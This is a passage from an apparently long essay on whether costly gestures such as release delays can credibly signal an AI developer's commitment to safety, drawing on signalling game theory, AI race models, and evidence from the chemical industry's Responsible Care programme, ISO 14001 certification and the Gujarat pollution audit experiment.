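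Forward induction cannot help if racing is always better. Suppose a lab that races while its rival paces gets 5 instead of 3, and the other payoffs stay the same. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each lab does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer pacing together to racing together. If Alder burns 0.5 and Birch paces, Alder gets 3.5 by pacing and 4.5 by racing. If Birch races, Alder gets −0.5 by pacing and 2.5 by racing. Alder loses the same 0.5 whether it paces or races, so racing is still its better choice. Birch therefore learns nothing from the sacrifice, and both labs race.

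Birch may not know which of these games Alder is playing. A committed developer may have the first set of payoffs, because it gets no satisfaction from winning a dangerous race, while a commercial one has the second. If Birch will pace only when it trusts Alder, being trusted raises the committed developer's payoff from 3 to 4 and the commercial developer's from 3 to 5. The commercial developer would therefore burn up to 2 to earn that trust, and the committed one only up to 1, so no amount of burning can show Birch that Alder is committed. Birch can infer pacing from burning only if it already knows that Alder would rather pace with it than exploit it.

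*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies when two firms that care only about profit would pace. In the model, each firm chooses how fast to advance, while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Once the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Of the two strategies, only racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low, only pacing is when it is high, and both are in between. Faster safety research and more patient firms favour pacing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds a similar range of possibilities for two competing countries, including one in which both would rather pause together than race but each fears pausing alone.

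A costly gesture can therefore help most at intermediate levels of risk, where each lab needs only a reason to expect the others to pace themselves. Even there, it shows only what a lab intends at the time. Fudenberg and Koh found that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until deployment, because a firm that stops pacing itself can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The leaders of several rival labs publicly endorsed pacing in the autumn of 2026, but none could see how fast the others were working.

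### Whether people reason this way

Economists have tested forward induction mostly on students playing for small sums. In *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games* (1993), Cooper, DeJong and colleagues let one player choose between a certain payoff and playing a battle of the sexes. According to forward induction, a player who turns down the certain payoff must be going for her favourite outcome. Without this option, players went for their own favourite about two-thirds of the time. If two people do this independently, they fail to coordinate in five games out of nine. Adding the option changed how people played, but Cooper and colleagues found only limited support for forward induction. Part of the effect arose because the option set one player apart, which gave both an obvious outcome to coordinate on.

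Other results are also mixed. According to Blume and colleagues, Brandts and Holt found in 1995 that forward induction predicted behaviour only in simple games, where it meant simply ruling out a dominated strategy. *An Experiment on Forward versus Backward Induction* found that the Harsanyi–Selten solution, a rival theory of how players choose among equilibria, fitted its data much better. It also found that concern for fairness, or gradual learning from simple starting beliefs, could explain the results.

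Huck and Müller (2005), in *Burning money and (pseudo) first-mover advantages*, tested money burning. The first player could burn part of her payoff before a battle of the sexes, and players did so only about 6% of the time. This low rate is consistent with the theory, which predicts that nobody will burn anything. A better test is whether having the option helps the first player. It seemed to help when Huck and Müller presented the game as a sequence of moves. But the first player had a similar advantage in a control treatment where she only chose between two identical games, so moving first may explain much of the effect. When they presented the whole game as a single table of strategies, the first player had no advantage.

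Blume and colleagues' own experiment is the closest to the pacing game. If both players cooperated, each got 1,000 points. A player who chose the safe action got 800 whatever the other did, and one who cooperated alone got nothing. Before choosing, each could send the other a message announcing an action. When messages were free, players used them regularly and usually cooperated. When messages had a small cost, players sent far fewer but cooperated about as often. When a message cost more than the 200 points that cooperation could add, most pairs played safe, as they did when no messages were possible.

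An option that people rarely used therefore made cooperation more likely, if it was worth using. The students behaved this way from the first rounds, so they didn't need trial and error to learn it. The result is encouraging for labs in the first pacing game, but the students could see every payoff and knew the other player could too. Two rival labs would each have to guess what the other expects to gain from winning.

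How often people use forward induction varies across these experiments and depends heavily on how the game is presented. People burn money more often, and gain more by it, when they see the game in pictures and have practised it first. Even then, they seem to infer a player's plan more easily from money the player burned than from money the player could have burned but did not. An AI company should therefore probably not rely on a rival to draw the right conclusion from a sacrifice the company chose not to make.

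### When burning reveals character

In *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (1987), Cho and Kreps used forward induction to work out what an unexpected act reveals about a player's type. Under their test, the *intuitive criterion*, when a player departs from what everyone expected, observers rule out any type that would have done better by conforming, however favourably observers responded to the departure. If a remaining type would gain by departing once observers reason this way, the original equilibrium fails the test.

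The criterion eliminates the pooling outcome in Spence's job market in which nobody studies and every worker earns the average wage of 1.5. Suppose a worker unexpectedly gets 0.75 units of education. Even if employers then paid her 2, a less productive worker would have only 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 left, less than the 1.5 she would earn without studying. Employers should therefore conclude that the worker is productive and pay her 2. Her education costs her only 0.375, so she nets 1.625, which is more than 1.5 and gives her a reason to study.

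This works because education costs productive workers less. If 0.75 units of education cost every worker 0.75, neither type would study for a wage of 2, and employers couldn't tell the types apart. An act that costs all types the same separates them only if being believed is worth more to some types than to others. A committed developer could therefore prove its commitment by burning money only if it burned more than trust is worth to a commercial developer and less than trust is worth to itself. If trust is worth $500m to both, burning money can't distinguish them, whatever the sum.

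*Price and Advertising Signals of Product Quality* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) describes a case where this condition holds. Suppose an expensive advertising campaign persuades customers that a new product is good. Any seller earns $20m from first purchases, but customers buy again only if they like the product, so only the seller of a good product earns another $50m from repeat purchases. A campaign that costs between $20m and $70m is then worthwhile only for that seller. The advertisements need not contain any information about the product, because customers can infer its quality from the expense.

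AI companies may be in a similar position with flaws that customers notice. Clients will leave if a model leaks their data, so a careful developer has more to gain from winning their business. Customers are much less likely to notice the dangers that worry regulators most. A model that could help someone design a weapon may write excellent software for years, and its developer would keep the repeat business whether or not it had been careful. Where trust brings lighter regulation, that trust may even be worth more to a commercial developer than to a careful one.

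A developer that only wants to burn money also has no reason to do it by delaying a model. Bernheim and Redding (1995), in *Optimal Money Burning*, noted that existing theory gave no basis for choosing among activities that each cost every type of company the same. They assume instead that companies differ in what each activity costs them, and find that taxing one of these activities can leave everyone better off and make it more common. A company that has to lose a certain sum to make its point can pay part of it in tax instead of wasting it all. By this reasoning, a payment into a public safety fund would be better than a pointless delay of equal cost. A delay is more informative than the payment only if the developer uses the time for something that a company committed to safety values more than other companies do.

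Companies usually explain their sacrifices, so outsiders have to interpret the explanation as well as the sacrifice. *Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Austen-Smith and Banks, 2000) added the option of burning money to Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk. Kartik later found an error in the paper's main theorem and offered a variant that kept some of its important implications. Kartik also applied a strong version of forward induction to the case where the largest sum the speaker can burn shrinks towards zero. Under a standard condition, the only outcome left is the most informative one that talk alone could have produced. The option of burning even a very small sum can therefore help players settle on the most useful way to talk. But such a small sum can't make talk informative where the speaker's interests rule that out, as they do when every developer wants the regulator to believe that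 it is committed.

A player can signal while burning less money if it commits to a rule in advance. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) models a state that commits to a rule before it learns how strongly it will want to defend a disputed object. The rule fixes how much the state will burn if it turns out to be resolved and how much if it does not. Since the state cannot depart from the rule, even the smallest visible sacrifice reveals its resolve. If the state is likely enough to be resolved, the best rule is to burn money only when it is unresolved, so that burning nothing shows resolve.

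An AI developer already knows how much it cares about safety, so it is too late for such a rule to reveal this. But it could bind itself before it knows how dangerous its next model will be. If it were legally required to wait an extra week whenever a model failed a certain test, outsiders would learn as much about the test result from that one-week delay as from a one-year delay.

### When rivals suspect the warning

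Alder might try to persuade Birch to slow down by warning it that AI has become more dangerous than Birch thinks. Birch has reason to be suspicious, because Alder would benefit if the warning worked. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) analyses this problem with two competing labs, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

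In this model, labs may refuse to act until the apparent risk is extremely high because they fear losing their place in the race, so even compelling warnings fail to produce joint action (a *hysteresis trap*). A lab may also disclose evidence selectively to make the danger look worse, which can undermine trust in all the evidence labs share. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify it itself.

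Verification could make a warning much more credible. Suppose Birch thinks there is a 20% chance of imminent danger, and expects Alder to issue a warning whenever the danger is real and half the time when it is not. A warning then raises Birch's estimate only to 33%. If Birch could check most of the evidence, and Alder therefore issued warnings only 10% of the time when there was no danger, the same warning would raise the estimate to 71%. Alder could try to compensate for the lack of verification by delaying a model of its own, but this would help only if Alder would lose more from the delay than it could gain by misleading Birch.

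Even a warning backed by proof can make a rival speed up. In Ding's *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), a lab can warn only if it has verifiable evidence that a dangerous capability exists, so the rival never doubts the danger. But dangerous capabilities are more common in advanced projects, so the rival may infer that it is falling behind and speed up. Labs with a large lead have the most to lose from this, and they withhold warnings more often.

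In Ding's model, all labs may even stay silent if they gain little from reporting and expect a rival to treat any lab that issues a warning as advanced. The intuitive criterion does not exclude this outcome, because both advanced and less advanced labs would gain from a warning if the rival did not react. Under a stricter test, D1, the rival should attribute an unexpected warning to the type of lab that would gain from it under a wider range of reactions. That type is the less advanced lab, which loses less when a rival speeds up. The rival then has no reason to hurry, so D1 excludes the outcome in which all labs stay silent.

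Rewarding labs for warnings produces more warnings, but over part of the range it also makes the rival more likely to speed up after each one. In that part of the range, doubling a lab's total benefit from reporting quadruples the overall chance that a warning will make the rival speed up. Ding found that a confidential reporting channel could greatly reduce the chance that the rival speeds up after a public warning. He also found that when a lab's only motive is to prevent an accident that would hurt everyone, its voluntary warnings reduce the expected risk even though they sometimes provoke the rival.

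A real accident would be harder to dismiss as manipulation, but it might not slow the race either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything. A limited disaster makes the players expect a catastrophe to be worse, but it hardly reduces the pressure to win and can even increase it. To have a decisive effect, the disaster would have to change what the players stand to gain by winning or lose by coming second.

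## Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a chemical release at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and pushed competing chemical firms into making joint promises. The whole industry's reputation suffered, because most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the US public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade body (called the American Chemistry Council since 2000), created Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had their own versions, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

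Members signed up to ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution, plant safety, workers' health, emergency planning, distribution, and the handling of products by suppliers and customers. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that the codes prescribed practices but not results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not specify an amount. A firm could comply by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each member graded its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the form.

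### Why nobody checked

The association's stated policy was to remove any member that persistently ignored Responsible Care, but it removed none in the first decade. Antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish each other, and punishing members also risks losing their dues. Nash explained in *Industry Codes of Practice* that trade associations depend on these dues, and that a firm under pressure can leave and still benefit from the association's lobbying.

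At first, firms had no deadline for putting the codes into practice, and only a hired consultant knew how each firm was doing. In 1996 the board set a deadline of the end of 1999 and began giving a committee the names of firms that lagged. Some firms reportedly resigned from the association when it pressed them to do more. One board member called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

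From 1994 members could also volunteer for an outside review, and about half had done so by July 2000. A team of industry managers and outsiders, including someone from the local community, visited each company and interviewed its staff. The team checked, for example, that the company had a written plan for transport accidents, but not whether the plan would work. The company owned the report and decided who could read it.

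### Who belonged, and whether they improved

Since 1987, US law has required manufacturing plants above a certain size to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to the government, which lets researchers check how much Responsible Care members pollute. King and Lenox used these reports for 3,606 chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

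About 130 of the firms belonged to Responsible Care in 1990. They tended to be large, well known and focused on chemicals, which makes sense because such firms suffer most when the industry has a bad name. But they also tended to pollute more than their size and branch would predict, and to work in dirtier branches. King and Lenox's estimates imply that an average firm had about a 3% chance of belonging. The chance was about 5% if the firm's emissions, relative to its branch, were one standard deviation above average, and about 9% if its branch was instead one standard deviation dirtier than average.

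Members also improved more slowly than non-members from 1990 to 1996. On King and Lenox's scale of relative emissions, where the standard deviation between firms was 0.8, members fell behind by about 0.045 a year, or about a third of a standard deviation over six years. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with its own record before and after joining or leaving, but few firms did either, so this test had little statistical power. They were therefore cautious about concluding that membership did harm, and more confident that it had not helped.

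The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by only about two. King and Lenox suggested that Responsible Care may have done more to improve firms outside it, perhaps by drawing critics' attention to them. Alternatively, members may have reported their early emissions more carefully, so they appeared to pollute more, and had fewer easy improvements left.

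### Separating the members from the membership

Comparing members with non-members mixes the effect of joining with differences in the kinds of firms that join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to separate the two by looking for influences on a firm's decision to join that should not affect pollution at a particular plant. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Responsible Care is now cheaper for Dow as a whole, so its Louisiana plant is more likely to be in the programme too, although nothing in Louisiana has changed. They could then compare members' plants with similar plants that were outside the programme for reasons unrelated to their own pollution. The method assumes that Dow does not apply the New Jersey improvements in Louisiana, because that would make Responsible Care's effect on pollution look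 better than it was.

An early draft covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. Before the results were adjusted for which firms chose to join, members' plants emitted about 20% more toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee than comparable plants. After the adjustment, the difference was 3% to 5% and no longer statistically significant, so much of the gap seems to come from the kind of firm that joined. Plausible effects of membership ranged from a 2% reduction in pollution to a 12% increase, and some versions of the analysis found increases of 7% to 9%.

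In the version they published in 2013, which covered 3,278 plants, they found a stronger effect. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, while pollution across the sample fell by about 4% a year. It is uncertain how much harm membership did, if any, but they did not find in either version that it reduced pollution on average. In the draft, the effect was worse at plants that had been clean. Membership clearly reduced pollution per employee at only about 1% of participating plants.

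### What a free label is worth to a polluter

*Adverse selection* occurs when an offer attracts mainly the people or firms that the other side would least like to deal with. Voluntary programmes are vulnerable to it because a label that makes firms look responsible benefits those with something to hide the most. Heavy polluters, for example, are more likely to face action from environmental groups, regulators and lawyers. King and Lenox compared membership to insurance, since after an accident a member could argue in court that it had followed the industry's accepted practice.

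A hypothetical programme charges firms $0.5m a year to use its label. The label is worth $1m a year to a clean firm, which already does everything the codes require, and $3m to a dirty firm, which would have to spend $4m to comply. If nobody checks, both firms join. The clean firm gains $0.5m, and the dirty firm gains $2.5m because it spends nothing on compliance. This is pooling, because both firms have the label and it doesn't distinguish between them. If the fee rises to $1.5m, the clean firm drops out but the dirty firm still gains $1.5m, so the label would then indicate a dirty firm.

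Checks can reverse this. Suppose inspectors catch some of the members that ignore the codes, and the programme expels them before they benefit from the label. If inspectors catch fewer than five in six, the dirty firm still profits on average from joining. If the programme also publishes the names of those it expels, and the bad publicity costs each of them $2m, catching half is enough to keep the dirty firm out. The clean firm pays the same fee as before and doesn't risk expulsion.

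Such a label should lose its value once outsiders notice which firms hold it. It can survive if outsiders cannot measure pollution themselves, or if part of its value, like the defence in court, does not depend on their opinion. Leading firms may also sustain it. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) named Dow and DuPont as companies with so much at stake in the industry's reputation that they would carry on even while others shirked.

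The history of Responsible Care fits only part of this account, because dirty firms did not rush to join. Of the firms that Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied, 126 belonged to the association in 1988, before the programme existed, and 142 in 2001. King and Lenox also found that firms joining later looked much like existing members, and that clean firms were not leaving to protect their reputations. Most members had joined for other reasons, such as lobbying, and got the Responsible Care label when the association adopted the programme. The programme's weak rules then let the dirtier members keep the label without changing much.

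### Programmes that expelled members

If the lack of sanctions was to blame, stricter programmes should have attracted cleaner firms. Lenox and Jennifer Nash tested this in 2003 by comparing four trade-association programmes in a sample of more than 4,000 US firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Lenox reported that dirtier firms were more likely to join at least one of the programmes, and cleaner firms were more likely to join another. Only the programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members that broke the rules.

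Lenox offered the link between expulsion and membership as speculation. The four programmes also differed in other ways, and four are too few to establish the link. For example, the textile industry's code was optional for members of its association. According to Nash, the firms that adopted it tended to supply brands such as The Gap and Levi's, which had their own codes of conduct. These firms might have been cleaner regardless of how the association treated rule-breakers.

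Chemical distributors, who buy from manufacturers and deliver to users, had the strictest enforcement in the 1990s. Their association launched its own code in 1991 and suspended several companies that missed the first deadline for reporting on themselves. It expelled three companies in 1995 for refusing to send their policies to an outside checker, and nine more for refusing on-site audits after it made them compulsory in 1998. Nash attributed this strictness to the manufacturers that supplied the distributors. Responsible Care required manufacturers to check their distributors, and the distributors preferred one common audit to a separate inspection by each supplier. A distributor without the label risked losing business, which gave the association far more power over its members than the manufacturers' association had. But the distributors' association would not publish the names of the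 firms it expelled, so they escaped part of the penalty.

The US nuclear power industry could threaten its members with stronger sanctions. King and Lenox described how its self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, twice passed its own assessment of a member to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. They concluded that a voluntary programme may need "informed outsiders" who can examine members and penalise them. There were also fewer nuclear companies, and regulation already shielded them from much competition, so the sanctions may not be the only reason the programme worked.

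### What the emissions records leave out

Defenders of Responsible Care can point to changes that emissions data would miss. Nash reported on interviews that researchers held in 1995 with staff at 16 medium-sized member companies. Some firms said the programme had merely led them to write down what they already did, while others described it as a new way of thinking. All 16 had begun auditing the safety of the companies that transported their chemicals, and several trained their distributors. Nearly all involved their employees more in local community relations. The association also ran workshops where firms could learn from each other. If non-members picked up the same methods, comparing members with non-members would understate the programme's benefit.

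The programme may also have achieved its founders' main aim, which was to limit the damage that an accident at one chemical company did to the others. This spillover grew after Bhopal and shrank once Responsible Care existed, which helped careful firms because they suffered less from a competitor's carelessness. The benefit to the public is less clear, since an industry can protect its reputation without making its plants any cleaner.

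The emissions figures also have weaknesses. Companies report their own emissions, and the figures do not include how much each plant produces, so both teams of researchers had to estimate output partly from the number of employees. King and Lenox's main comparison explained less than 7% of the variation in how fast firms improved. Most importantly, routine emissions are a poor measure of the risk of a catastrophe like the one at Bhopal, which prompted the programme. A company could have become much less likely to have such an accident without reducing its routine emissions.

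### Outside certification

The association eventually accepted that it needed outside checks. In October 2002, Lenox criticised the low cost of joining and the lack of enforcement. The association replied in The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. From 2005, every member needed third-party certification of its Responsible Care system.

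In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic examined whether certification made members' plants safer. They followed 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010 and compared how accidents changed at members' plants and at other chemical plants after the rule took effect. They found no statistically significant difference, on average, in the probability or severity of accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so they could have missed a moderate improvement.

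Andrew King has been more positive about the reforms. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he cited a federal government report that credited his research with Lenox for helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. He also argued that the more successful programmes tend to have impartial checks, along with pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. Certification provides an impartial check, but it deters poor performers only if auditors are willing to refuse them a certificate.

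Outsiders have no reason to think better of a firm for adopting a label, however demanding its promises, if an undeserving firm could easily have adopted it too. The same is true of a release delay.

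## ISO 14001 and who pays the auditor

For years, chemical firms could use the Responsible Care label without letting any outsider check their plants. ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that any organisation can adopt, comes with a system of outside auditors. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) launched it in 1996 and counted more than 670,000 adopters worldwide in PR Newswire's *New global research highlights significant environmental benefit of ISO 14001* (2026). The standard is therefore a good test of whether outside checks are enough to make a voluntary label informative.

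### What the certificate covers

An auditor who certifies a factory confirms that it has an *environmental management system*, a set of procedures for handling its effects on the environment. The factory must review its current practices, set objectives, train its staff, assign responsibilities, and plan how to correct problems, but it does not have to reach any particular level of cleanliness. The final draft of the latest edition, ISO's *Environmental management systems* (2026), contains no specific criteria for environmental performance, although ISO promoted it as putting performance before process. Two plants that make the same product can hold the same certificate even if one pollutes ten times as much as the other.

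A factory hires an outside firm, known as a certification body, to audit and certify it, since ISO does not issue certificates. National accreditation bodies can vouch for a certification body's competence, but accreditation is optional, according to ISO's *How to become a certification body*. Outsiders can look up certificates in a global database, but ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification* says it lists only accredited ones.

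Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, put the initial cost of a management system and its audit at $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility. An official at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told them that large facilities spent about $1m on average. Certified firms also pay for yearly audits and the staff time these take, and they risk an auditor discovering a breach of the law.

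In return, certified firms benefit from being trusted. Ford, General Motors and Toyota announced that they would favour certified suppliers. All nine US regulators whom Potoski and Prakash interviewed saw the certificate as a sign of some commitment, though one said that very few regulators would give its holders an "auto pass".

### What a distant buyer can infer

King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005), in *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions*, asked whether the certificate works like the diploma in Spence's job market model. Earlier research suggested that it might, because firms with experience in preventing pollution could set up a management system more cheaply. If buyers also pay clean suppliers more, we would expect only clean plants to certify.

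A study of 7,899 US manufacturing facilities from 1995 to 2001 measured each facility's toxic waste relative to its size and industry, as King and Lenox had for Responsible Care. Facilities were more likely to certify if their likely buyers were far away or abroad, which suggests that buyers learn something from the certificate that they cannot see for themselves. But certified facilities tended to generate more waste than their peers, so a buyer could not take the certificate as proof of a clean plant.

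The certificate did indicate that a facility had a management system. Facilities had to tell the government where their ideas for cutting waste came from, and King and colleagues took answers such as internal audits or a formal employee suggestion scheme as evidence of a working system. Certified facilities were more likely to give such answers, and facilities that gave them went on to improve. King and colleagues found no significant sign that certification itself led to improvement, but most certificates were too recent for a firm conclusion.

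They also noticed that the more a standard helps weak performers, the less reliably it signals strong performance. Suppose a certificate costs any plant $100,000 and brings it $60,000 in profit from new orders. The procedures save a well-run plant $10,000, because it had little waste left to cut, and save a badly run plant $70,000. The well-run plant would lose $30,000 by certifying and the badly run one would gain $30,000, so only the badly run plant certifies. Safety work during a release delay could have the same effect if a careless developer has more embarrassing flaws to fix and so gains more from the extra weeks.

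### Whether certified plants behave better

Potoski and Prakash reached a more favourable conclusion about ISO 14001. They studied 3,709 US facilities subject to clean air rules, of which 151 were certified by the end of 2001, and counted the months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed each facility as out of compliance. Certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%, a difference of about four days a year.

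That comparison ignores which facilities chose to join. Facilities with middling compliance records were more likely to join than those that always or never complied. Potoski and Prakash therefore adjusted for each facility's past compliance, size and inspections, and for unmeasured differences between facilities that joined and those that did not. They estimated that certification reduced the time out of compliance by 7.7 percentage points, or about four weeks a year. Most of this reduction depends on the model's estimate of how certified facilities would have performed without certification, so it is less certain than a difference visible in the raw averages. Their later book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, concluded that certified facilities comply better and, on average, pollute less.

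In *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, Michael Toffel found that ISO 14001 had attracted cleaner companies and that adopting it led to further improvement. He contrasted this with earlier findings on voluntary programmes that lacked independent verification, and suggested that verification may explain the difference. But he warned that the size and significance of his results varied substantially with the comparison group and performance measure.

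The choice of comparison group may explain part of the conflict with King and colleagues. An EPA-funded research project found that facilities with poor records for their industry were more likely to certify, but that these facilities outperformed other plants in the same firm and operated in relatively clean industries. A buyer choosing between competing suppliers needs the comparison within an industry, where certifying facilities compare least favourably.

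Evidence from outside the United States is inconclusive. *The impact of ISO 14001 on corporate environmental performance* compared certified and uncertified Swedish manufacturers in six environmental areas and found no significant difference in how their rates of improvement changed. ISO has publicised preliminary research on 83 countries, in which a 1% rise in certificates was associated with a 0.14% fall in greenhouse gas emissions per unit of GDP. But this correlation is at the country level, and countries where certificates are spreading may be cutting emissions for other reasons.

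### Certified on paper

Some of the disagreement may arise because firms with the same certificate do very different things. Yin and Schmeidler, in *Why do Standardized ISO 14001 Environmental Management Systems Lead to Heterogeneous Environmental Outcomes?*, surveyed all certificate holders in the United States and found great variation in how they put the standard into practice. A factory can write the manual, pass the audit and then ignore the manual until the next audit. Management scholars call this gap between certificate and practice *decoupling*.

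Certified facilities as a whole did not differ significantly from uncertified ones in environmental performance. When researchers took account of how well facilities implemented the standard, those that did it well performed better than uncertified facilities, while those that did it badly showed no significant difference. The practices seem to help, but a buyer who sees only the certificate cannot tell how well its holder has implemented them.

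Firms appear to decide how far to comply based on who might notice. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found that certified firms in China adjusted their compliance according to what their customers preferred, how closely those customers monitored them, and what penalties the firms expected. If the auditor were thorough, customers would have less need to monitor.

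### How a lenient auditor makes a signal cheap

Suppose a certificate is worth $150,000 to any plant, and an honest auditor charges $20,000. A careful plant already has the required procedures, so it gains $130,000 by certifying. A careless plant would have to spend another $200,000 to pass, so it does not certify. The outcome is separating, and the certificate is credible because only careful plants have it.

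A second auditor now offers to certify any plant for $5,000 without visiting it. The careless plant accepts and gains $145,000. The careful plant has reason to switch too, because it would save $15,000 and buyers cannot tell the two auditors apart. The certificate was informative because only a careless plant had to spend $200,000 to earn it. Now both plants can get one for $5,000, so a plant's claim to be well managed is close to cheap talk again, even though an auditor has certified it.

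An honest auditor loses its clients to lenient competitors unless it becomes lenient too. Fear of losing its licence might keep it honest. If a false certificate earns an auditor $4,000 and exposure would cost it $100,000 in future profits, it should refuse when the chance of exposure is above 4%. But if nobody repeats the audit, that chance may be close to zero.

A reputation for strictness could also be valuable, since buyers might pay more attention to a strict auditor's certificates, but they would have to know which auditors are strict. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, accepted that reputation gives auditors better incentives when there are only a few of them, but pointed out that this had not kept reporting reliable in the United States without regulatory oversight. In every market they knew of,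 the audited party hired its own auditor.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

Duflo and colleagues tested what happens when the audited party no longer chooses and pays its auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, a court had required heavily polluting plants to submit yearly audits since 1996. Each plant chose and paid an auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report.

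Nobody involved trusted the audit results. Plants that hired their own auditors paid about $480 on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800. For $480, auditors could hardly have taken all the readings they reported.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat, in 2009 and 2010. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four changes:

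- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues called these visits *backchecks*.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The more accurate half of auditors got about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800, and the least accurate quarter $700.

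The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of those plants, which showed how honest the old system was. For particulates, a harmful air pollutant, auditors had reported only 7% of readings above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. The auditors' figures also clustered suspiciously just inside the limit:

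| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditor | 73% | 39% |
| According to the backcheck | 19% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors hired by the plants falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution when the plant did not pay them, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Some false reporting continued, as the gap between 39% and 14% in the table suggests.

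Plants also polluted less once the regulator could expect accurate reports. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the average effect. When Duflo and colleagues limit the influence of the highest readings, the effect falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

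Only the worst plants cleaned up because the regulator mostly saved its harshest penalties for them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit. An honest audit therefore posed little risk to a plant slightly above the limit.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. But the changes probably work best together. If plants still chose their auditors, those with a reputation for leniency would win more business even with some backchecks. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor could take the higher fee and invent the numbers as before. The experiment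 lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warned that the backcheckers might eventually collude with the auditors.

ISO 14001 auditors have the conflict of interest that the experiment removed, but they judge procedures instead of measuring pollution. A second team can check a pollution reading by sampling the same chimney ten days later, whereas two honest auditors might disagree about whether a training programme is adequate. Backchecks would probably be harder to run for ISO 14001, and an auditor who wanted to please a client could do so more easily.

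### A certificate compared with a delay

Certification costs a large factory $1m, much less than a release delay would cost a developer. At the hypothetical loss of $100m a week used earlier, a developer would give up 100 times as much in one week. Spending $1m is weak evidence of how much profit a large company would sacrifice for safety, so even an honest certificate would hardly distinguish a committed developer from a commercial one.

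Certificates are easier to check than delays, at least on the surface. Anyone can confirm in a few minutes that an accredited certificate exists, but this shows only that an auditor signed it. When a developer delays a release, outsiders mostly have to take its word that the model was ready. The Gujarat plants' readings were also unreliable until someone independent repeated them.

An ISO 14001 certificate is more closely tied to everyday conduct than a release delay is, because it covers procedures that a firm is supposed to follow all year and an auditor checks them annually. A delay is one decision about one model, and the developer may return to its old habits with the next. But a costly delay is better evidence of what a developer would give up for safety, since a developer could follow inexpensive procedures diligently and still refuse to postpone a profitable launch.

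An independent evaluator inside the company could establish whether a model was ready for release and what the engineers did during the delay, which would make the delay far more informative. But if the developer chose and paid the evaluator, it could find one who reported what it wanted, just as the factory owners in Gujarat could.

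## GPT-2 in 2019 and the first Claude in 2022

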